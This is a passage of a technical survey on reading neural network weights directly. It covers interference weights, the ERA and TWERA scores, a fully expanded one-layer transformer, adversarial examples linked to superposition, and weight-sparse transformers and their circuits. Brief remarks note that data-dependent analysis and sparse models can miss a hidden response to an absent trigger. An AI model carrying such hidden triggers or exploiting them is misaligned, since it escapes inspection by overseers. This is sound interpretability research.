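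This score multiplies the virtual weight by the average activation of s, with each position counting in proportion to the activation of t. Weak activations matter less, which is useful because they are often polysemantic. Dividing by E[a_t] stops the score from shrinking just because feature t is rare.

Suppose feature t is active on 20 of 1,000 tokens, always with strength 4. Three earlier features have these invented weights and activations:

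| Earlier feature | Virtual weight | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never active with t | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Active on 5 of the 20 tokens, strength 2 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.25 |
| Active on every token, strength 10 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

Both measures remove the connection that is never used, but they also reverse the order of the other two, giving the smallest weight the highest score. Anthropic's researchers found in practice that many extremely small virtual weights had high TWERA scores. Both measures also miss inhibition. If s always prevents t from becoming active, the two are never active together, so the connection scores zero however important it is.

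*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* reports that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens because the two features they connect were never active together. Anthropic's researchers examined this further in an 18-layer research model, using all the connections of 1,000 features and about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion went unused. The researchers call this result suggestive rather than conclusive, since a larger sample might include texts where the features are active together.

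Reweighting made the connections easier to read. One feature in the 18-layer model makes the model more likely to name a game. Many of the feature's largest raw weights connected it to unrelated features, but far more of its top connections made sense when the researchers ranked them by TWERA.

They also tried restricting the analysis to one narrow subject, addition. They gave the models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features that were active on at least 10 of them. Most of the remaining virtual weights were interpretable without reweighting. For instance, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" had positive weights to features for answers ending in 5. Outside such narrow subjects, they mostly found the connections hard to understand.

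Olah and colleagues used a toy model to compare four easily computed estimates of a weight's importance: its size, its expected attribution, its target-weighted attribution, and how often it has any effect. They counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. The estimates looked much more promising when judged by how much of the total benefit they recovered than by how many real weights they found. Benefit recovered is probably the better measure, because missing an important weight does more harm than missing several minor ones.

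Using compressed sensing to recover the ideal weights directly assumes that the stored matrix is a sum of ideal weights, as in the formula above. Olah and colleagues give a counterexample to this assumption. Suppose a network stores two features in one dimension, as 1 and −1, and has to double each. A single weight of 2 doubles both, but the formula gives 2 × 1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) × (−1) = 4. When features can share a weight in this way, the stored weight is closer to a maximum than to a sum.

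A more basic objection to ERA and TWERA is that they make the reading depend on data again. *Circuit Insights* points out that TWERA scores often differ substantially from the raw weights and are sensitive to the choice of text. Depending on data also makes rare behaviour harder to find. If a model has a hidden response to a trigger that is absent from the sample, the connections from the trigger score zero, as interference does.

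WeightLens avoids this dependence by selecting connections by size and then checking them. The check matters because size alone can be misleading, even in a very small language model.

### A one-layer model written out in full

Turner and colleagues trained a language model small enough for them to test individual virtual weights by their effect on the loss. It has 4 heads, 1,024 ReLU neurons, a residual stream of 256 numbers and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, which makes about 2.9 million parameters. They left out normalisation, so every path through the model is a fixed product of matrices. Then they replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features and multiplied out all the paths:

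| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Token or position to logit | 21.0 million |
| Token or position to feature | 21.0 million |
| Feature to logit | 16.8 million |
| Token or position to logit, through a head | 83.9 million |
| Token or position to feature, through a head | 83.9 million |
| Pairs of tokens or positions in QK matrices | 104.9 million |

There are about 331 million weights in total, more than 100 times the number of parameters. Once the transcoder's error is added back, these weights reproduce the model's output exactly.

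One example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The direct path from the current token ranks " Mrs" first, the attention path "ely" and the MLP path "ATION". The model predicts "E" because it is the only continuation that all three paths score fairly high.

The largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to a logit is the one to the token "utions". This token never follows "IN" in the training text, so the weight can only make the predictions worse. The direct path doesn't pass through the transcoder, so a faulty dictionary can't be the cause. Turner and colleagues believe this is the first interference weight demonstrated in a trained transformer by measuring its effect on the training loss.

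They score each weight in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the model's predictions:

effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)].

The list a contains the amount the weight adds to each logit, and Var_p is the variance of that list when each token counts in proportion to its predicted probability p. Variance is a sensible measure because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the predictions unchanged. If a weight w connects a source with activation s to a single logit j, the formula becomes

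½ w² E[s² p_j(1 − p_j)].

Suppose w is 2 and the source is active, with strength 1, on one token in 1,000. If the model gives token j a probability of 0.3 when the source is active, the effectiveness is 4.2 × 10⁻⁴. If the probability is one in a million, the effectiveness is 2 × 10⁻⁹. A large weight can therefore be ineffective if other paths make its token very unlikely whenever the source is active.

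Helpfulness is ΔL, the average rise in loss when the weight is removed. For a weight to a single logit, it equals

E[log(1 − p_j(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw · 1(j is the next token)].

With the same weight and a probability of 0.3, the first term is −0.30 each time the source is active, and the second adds 2 whenever j is the next token. The weight helps overall only if j comes next more than 15 percent of the time. For "IN" and "utions", the second term is always zero.

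Turner and colleagues estimated effectiveness for all 331 million weights in one pass over about 537 million tokens. Helpfulness takes much more computation to measure when a weight acts on a feature or an attention score. Even telling whether a weight helps overall takes a lot of data, because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others. They therefore used only samples of weights when measuring helpfulness across all weight types, with a billion tokens of data.

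The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". The highest-ranked weights by effectiveness all lead to plausible continuations in capitals, with "T" first and "E" second. But effectiveness varies over ten orders of magnitude without a gap, so there is no clear boundary between effective and ineffective weights.

The largest raw weights are helpful for some features but not for others. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, they lead to Chinese punctuation and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, which is helpful. But the largest weights for a feature that responds to the ends of French words lead to Arabic script. Ranking by effectiveness moves the Arabic-script weights down the list, though some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones.

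Another feature is active on line breaks in blocks of program code. Its largest positive inputs come from position, but they are weak evidence that the feature counts places in the text, because position also reaches it through attention and the two contributions almost cancel. The feature's weight from the line-break token is small, and its strongest negative weights come from spaces and other whitespace. The most effective weights suggest that attention detects that the text is code, for spaces and line breaks alike, and that the negative weights keep the feature inactive on spaces.

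### A better filter or a better basis

Turner and colleagues hoped that removing interference weights would leave a sparse model that people could read. They removed weights in order of effectiveness, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text in nats, the unit of cross-entropy when it uses natural logarithms:

| Share of weights kept | Number kept | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
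| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.070 |

For comparison, the full model has a loss of 3.38, and assigning every token the same probability would give a loss of 8.32. Removing 70 or even 85 percent of the weights therefore does little harm. But keeping only 1 percent, roughly the number of parameters in the original model, badly hurt performance. Removing weights by size gave far worse results at every level.

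Almost all of the most effective weights were helpful. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective helpful weight of each type was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. The moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful ones.

To find the limit of what any filter could remove, they measured the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen weights. On average, 47.6 percent were helpful. Counting only weights whose helpfulness is clearly distinguishable from zero still leaves tens of percent, or tens of millions of weights in a one-layer model. Most of the benefit comes from fewer weights. Keeping 2.43 percent of all weights (about 8 million) would preserve 90 percent of the summed helpfulness, and keeping 13.6 percent (about 45 million) would preserve 99 percent. Both counts are still larger than the original model's 2.9 million parameters.

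Turner and colleagues conclude that a better basis would help more than a better filter. Filtering by effectiveness already removes about as many weights as seems possible from the helpfulness measurements, so they doubt that another way of scoring the same weights would do much better. The same model might need far fewer weights if its units were different. Suppose 500 tokens that end French words each raise the logits of 500 tokens that begin them. The table then contains 250,000 helpful weights, none of which a filter should remove. With a single unit for "French" in between, 1,000 weights would be enough.

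The case is strong for keeping nearly all of the model's performance, but weaker if a reader can accept some loss. Scaling the sample up to all 331 million weights gives a total helpfulness of about 6 nats, so giving up 10 percent of it would lose about 0.6 nats. Removing the harmful weights, which add up to about 0.5 nats, could offset much of that loss. A perfect filter might then keep only a few percent of the weights at a tolerable loss. This is a rough estimate, because the effects of removing many weights together do not add up, and measuring the helpfulness of every weight takes a lot of compute even in this model.

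The transcoder and the training could also be improved. Several of the transcoder's features are polysemantic, the four heads probably are too, and the model's loss was still falling when training stopped. Turner and colleagues also expect interference in other decompositions. Splitting the weight matrices into components and multiplying those of successive layers together also produces virtual weights. Researchers could target interference directly by training a transcoder whose features each depend on only a few earlier ones.

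### Whether interference can be ignored

Interference weights affect the model's output, so whether a reader can leave them out depends on what the reader wants to learn. Olah and colleagues think they can probably be ignored, or at least matter much less than real weights, when the question is whether a model is aligned, because interference comes from compression and training does not select for it. But they say this claim needs serious scrutiny, and that whether anyone can analyse a whole model through its weights may depend on it.

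Results from the one-layer model give them some support on ordinary text. In the random sample, the combined effect of the harmful weights was only about 8 percent as large as that of the helpful ones. However, these effects were averaged over training text, and someone who wants the model to fail can choose a different input.

An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often too small for a person to notice, that makes a network give the wrong answer. Elhage, Hume and colleagues found preliminary evidence in their toy models that adversarial examples are linked to superposition. Interference could explain the link. Suppose a feature has strength 1 and a hundred others each interfere with it through a weight of −0.1. On ordinary inputs, only a few of the hundred are active, so the feature stays active. An attacker who raises all hundred by 0.1 subtracts 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, which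 cancels the feature.

Later experiments support the link, mostly in small networks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports that superposition can control robustness in toy models, and tests the connection in ResNet18, a standard image classifier. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, argue that interference can explain why particular attacks succeed and why an attack designed for one model often works on another. On the second point, they argue that correlations in the data lead different models to arrange their features in similar ways. Interference weights differed between copies in the toy models of Olah and colleagues, which seems to conflict with this, but the features in those models were independent.

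If interference does cause adversarial examples in language models, a filtered set of weights may describe what a model learned without showing how an attacker could make it fail. A connection can score zero on ordinary text because its two features never occur together there, but an attacker can look for an input that activates both.

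## Models with most weights set to zero

Another approach is to train a model whose weights are directly readable, rather than search an ordinary trained model for directions that make its weights readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers in which as few as one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A neuron in such a model has only a few input and output connections, so a person can list them all.

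### Three ways for a layer to be simple

A matrix has sparse weights if most of its entries are zero, so that few connections exist. This is easy to confuse with two other properties. A layer has sparse activations if few of its units are active on any one input, as in a sparse dictionary. A matrix has low rank if its output varies in only a few directions. None of these implies another:

| Only property | Rows of the matrix | Non-zero weights | Rank | Active outputs |
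|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse weights | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 2 of 4 | 2 | Both, for (1, 1) |
| Low rank | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 4 of 4 | 1 | Both, for (1, 0) |
| Sparse activations | (1, 1), (1, −1) | 4 of 4 | 2 | One, for (1, 1) or (1, −1) |

Two non-zero entries out of four is hardly sparse, but the 768 × 768 matrix of the same form has 768 non-zero entries out of 589,824 and still has full rank. Whether activations are sparse depends on the inputs as well as the weights. The matrix in the last row has two active outputs for the input (1, 0).

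Sparsity also depends on the choice of axes, because rotating the residual stream would make most of the zeros in a sparse model's matrices nonzero. Training that forces weights to be zero therefore favours particular axes, which makes individual coordinates of the stream more likely to represent something.

### Training and pruning

Gao and colleagues trained a GPT-2-like transformer on Python code. After every update, they kept the largest entries of each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first and lowered the share over the first half of training. The optimiser still computes an update for every entry, so a zeroed weight can become nonzero again if its update is large enough. This method limits what the model can learn, unlike removing virtual weights from a finished model. They also zeroed about three quarters of the activations at several points in the model,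 because some sparsity there helped.

One matrix stays dense. It adds an amount to each logit that depends only on the current token, like W_U W_E in a model with no layers. Its entries connect tokens directly, so they are readable, and the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens often follow each other.

To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. They define a node as one neuron, one coordinate of a head's queries, keys or values, or one coordinate that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. For each task, they use an optimiser to search for the smallest set of nodes that achieves a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the right answer. They fix every other node at its average value over the training text.

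On average across the tasks, the circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. Removing only a circuit's nodes from the sparse model severely damaged performance on that task, so the nodes were necessary as well as sufficient.

### A circuit with nine edges

In one task, the model has to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The opening token is `("` or `('`. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

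1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening tokens, one to each. They write to two coordinates of the stream. Coordinate 985 is positive at either token, and coordinate 460 is positive at a double quote and negative at a single one.
2. A later attention head uses coordinate 985 for its key and coordinate 460 for its value. Its query is roughly constant, so it attends to the opening quote.
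3. The head copies the value to the current position, where its sign determines whether the model predicts `")` or `')`.

The two neurons and the head's key and value coordinates have 41 edges in total, including the 9 in the circuit. Gao and colleagues therefore think that someone could trace this circuit without examples of the task. They also tested the claim that the query is constant by replacing it with a constant on all kinds of code. This raised the loss by 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ nats per token, while removing the query raised it by 1.47 × 10⁻⁴, so treating the query as constant misses about 18 percent of what it contributes.

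A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with `]` or `]]`. One head attends equally to all the text so far and averages a value that is high at each `[`. A later head tests whether the average exceeds a threshold. Suppose the value is 1 at a bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. One bracket in ten tokens gives 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the model correctly closes the first list with `]` and the second with `]]`. But two brackets in forty tokens give only 0.05, so the model is likely to close a long nested list with `]` by mistake. An unmatched `[` in an earlier comment raises the average, so the model is likely to close a flat list with `]]` if the average passes the threshold.

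Gao and colleagues found both predicted errors in the complete model. This is good evidence for the reading, because the errors occurred on texts unlike those used to find the circuit. But the circuit would be harder to find without a task. Its six coordinates have 283 edges, and other components that they left out of the description have another 1,217. They hand-picked circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each.

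### What sparsity costs

When the total number of parameters is fixed, models with fewer non-zero weights have smaller circuits but a higher loss. Enlarging the matrices while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same lowers the loss and makes the circuits smaller, because training can choose from more possible connections and each neuron has fewer non-zero ones. Longer training also lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

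Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar capability. AI chips multiply solid blocks of numbers quickly but are inefficient when the nonzero weights are scattered. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones. In a forum post of the same title, Leo Gao (2025) therefore thinks it unlikely that anyone will train frontier models this way. He hopes instead for one fully interpretable model, perhaps as capable as GPT-3.

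### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

A small circuit can solve a task differently from the model it came from. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer models on simple stories and repeated the pruning. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model, as Gao and colleagues had found. On the third, telling questions from statements, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits. The circuits looked readable, but several did not match the models they came from.

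Drori used pruning to find a circuit even for a nonsense task. In the real task, the correct continuation of a text such as "when leo ran to the beach" is "he". For the nonsense task, Drori changed the target to "is" for male names and "when" for female ones. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95 percent accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task.

In one circuit for the real task, a head attended equally to every token, whereas in the full model it attended strongly to the name. The circuit still worked because the values it kept were large only at names. Some nodes also changed their function. One was positive at male names in the full model but negative at female names in the circuit.

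The clearest mismatch between the circuits and the full model came from sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun has to match the first name. All the texts used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. The full model can't be relying on that rule, because it gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 when both names had the same gender. Drori ran the pruning 100 times and kept the 77 circuits that reached the target loss. Many of them used the opposite-gender rule and failed when both names had the same gender.

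Normalisation may be one cause. Suppose the residual stream has a component of 10 along the direction that raises the right logit and 100 along the others. After division by the stream's length, the useful component is about 0.1. If a circuit reduces both components to 1, the useful component becomes 0.71 after division, about seven times larger even though the circuit kept only a tenth of the original signal. When Drori fixed the divisor at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger. They handled names of the same gender better in one model but worse in another, so fixing the divisor does not fully solve the problem.

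Drori blames the pruning algorithm and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. Drori also set removed nodes to zero, where Gao and colleagues had used averages. Zeros gave Drori smaller circuits, but Drori suspects that averages might have been more faithful. Another experimenter replied to the post that averages had generally given them smaller circuits. Gao and colleagues had already conceded that their circuits don't pass a stricter test, which replaces a node outside the circuit with values it takes on other texts. The bracket circuit is less open to Drori's objection than most, because predictions based on it came true in the complete model.

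Another reply came from a researcher who had seen the same problem when pruning rank-one parts of weight matrices. An optimiser can choose what to delete so that the errors cancel. If deleting one node lowers the correct logit by 5 and deleting another raises it by 5, deleting both looks harmless. The proposed remedy is to let an adversary choose which nodes outside the circuit to delete. It would delete only the node that lowers the logit, showing that the circuit is incomplete.

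### Testing one weight at a time

Testing single weights avoids this problem, because the rest of the model stays intact. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim applied their test, in which a language model writes a rule for when a weight matters, to non-zero MLP weights from two sparse models and two dense ones. About 99 percent of the weights in the Python model from Gao and colleagues are zero, and about 98 percent in Drori's sparse model. The table shows the percentage of sampled weights that passed:

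| Model | Same text | One new sample | Reliably, on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31 percent for sparse models, which doesn't match any of these columns. By the strictest measure, most non-zero weights have no confirmed rule, even in the sparse models.

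Sparse models may have an advantage because they have fewer nonzero weights, so each weight tends to matter more and its rule is easier to confirm. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that sparse models still did better when comparing weights with similar effects, but the dense models had few weights with large effects to compare. Changing the language model that writes the rules moved the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but did not change how the four models ranked.

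Some failures reflect the limits of the rules, which can refer only to nearby tokens. For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the best rule about the current token alone scored −0.98, where 0.75 is a pass. A rule that could also refer to up to eight earlier tokens scored 0.83, because whether a quotation mark opens or closes a string depends on what came before. A weight that responds to the meaning of a longer passage would fail even if its function were simple.

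Single weights can show more than a neuron's label. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers and has nine non-zero incoming weights. The rules for these weights distinguish numbers with one, two and three digits. But each rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes then.

### Splitting a dense matrix into two sparse ones

Training a sparse model from scratch doesn't explain an existing dense one. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, try to obtain sparse connections from a finished model. They approximate a weight matrix as a product,

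W ≈ AB,

where A and B are both mostly zeros. Yan and colleagues write activations as row vectors, so unit i reads an activation h along column i of A and writes along row i of B. Each unit is therefore a rank-one piece with few connections at either end. The method minimises the average of ‖hW − hAB‖² over a sample of activations, while limiting the number of non-zero entries in A and B. A version without data minimises the difference between W and AB directly.

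Most of the experiments replace a single MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, or Qwen3.5-27B. Yan and colleagues compared circuits only between replacements whose losses differed by at most 0.001. The sparse factors needed less than 1 percent of the data that transcoders and other trained replacements required, and their circuits had fewer edges than those built from the trained replacements or from exact SVD pieces. However, counting edges favours sparse factors by design, because an SVD piece connects to almost every coordinate even if its function is simple.

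They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices at once only in GPT-2 small. The errors accumulated, and the loss on new text was 3.90. They then retrained the non-zero entries on next-token prediction for 20.6 million tokens, which lowered the loss to 3.44. A sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of non-zero weights reached 3.45 after 2.88 billion tokens. Both models kept about a third of the weights, so they were far less sparse than Gao and colleagues' models.

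Sparse Weight Decomposition therefore starts from a trained model's weights but produces a substitute for them. For the GPT-2 matrix with 75 percent sparsity, the norm of the difference between W and AB was 0.42 times the norm of W when AB was fitted to activations, and 0.37 times when it was fitted without data. Fitting to activations preserved the matrix less well but the model's behaviour better. Retraining then drops the requirement that the entries match GPT-2's weights or outputs.

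The units are also not unique, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge. B is sparse in the arbitrary coordinates of GPT-2's residual stream, so rotating those coordinates would generally give different units. Yan and colleagues examined six units in a greater-than circuit, and four seemed to concern numbers, quantities or measurements. Six units are too few to show how readable the factors are in general.

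### From a sparse model to a dense one

Gao and colleagues tried to connect sparse and dense models directly. They trained a four-layer sparse model alongside a four-layer dense one whose weights stayed fixed. They placed what they call a bridge before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge is a pair of learned maps, one that converts the dense model's activations to the sparse model's and one that does the reverse. They trained the maps to convert accurately, and they also trained hybrids, which start in one model and finish in the other, to match the dense model's predictions.

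They then changed one coordinate in the sparse model and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. Changing the coordinate for the type of quotation mark made the dense model much more likely to predict a single quote after a double one. A similar edit, which made a line beginning with `return` look like one beginning with `while`, had a weaker effect. These edits show that the dense model uses related directions, but they don't show that it computes them through the same connections.

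Gao and colleagues also found that sparse and dense models have difficulty with the same tokens. The per-token losses of a sparse and a dense model had a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.94 for two dense models with different random starting points. This is weak evidence for a shared mechanism, because a token that is hard to predict will be hard for almost any model. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting, where many different algorithms give the same result.

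Drori's two rules for pronouns show how this could mislead someone who studied only the sparse model. Both rules give the same answers whenever the two names differ in gender, so only other sentences can reveal which one a model uses. Sparse training, unlike dense training, also favours whichever method needs the fewest weights. The bracket circuit could provide a more demanding test. If a dense model linked to it by bridges also closed long nested lists with too few brackets, at the lengths predicted from the sparse weights, that would be evidence that the two models share a method.

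Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged sparse models only on a narrow subject that matters for safety, such as deception or refusal. This would take less compute, but like a dictionary, such a model could still miss a response if its training texts don't include the trigger.
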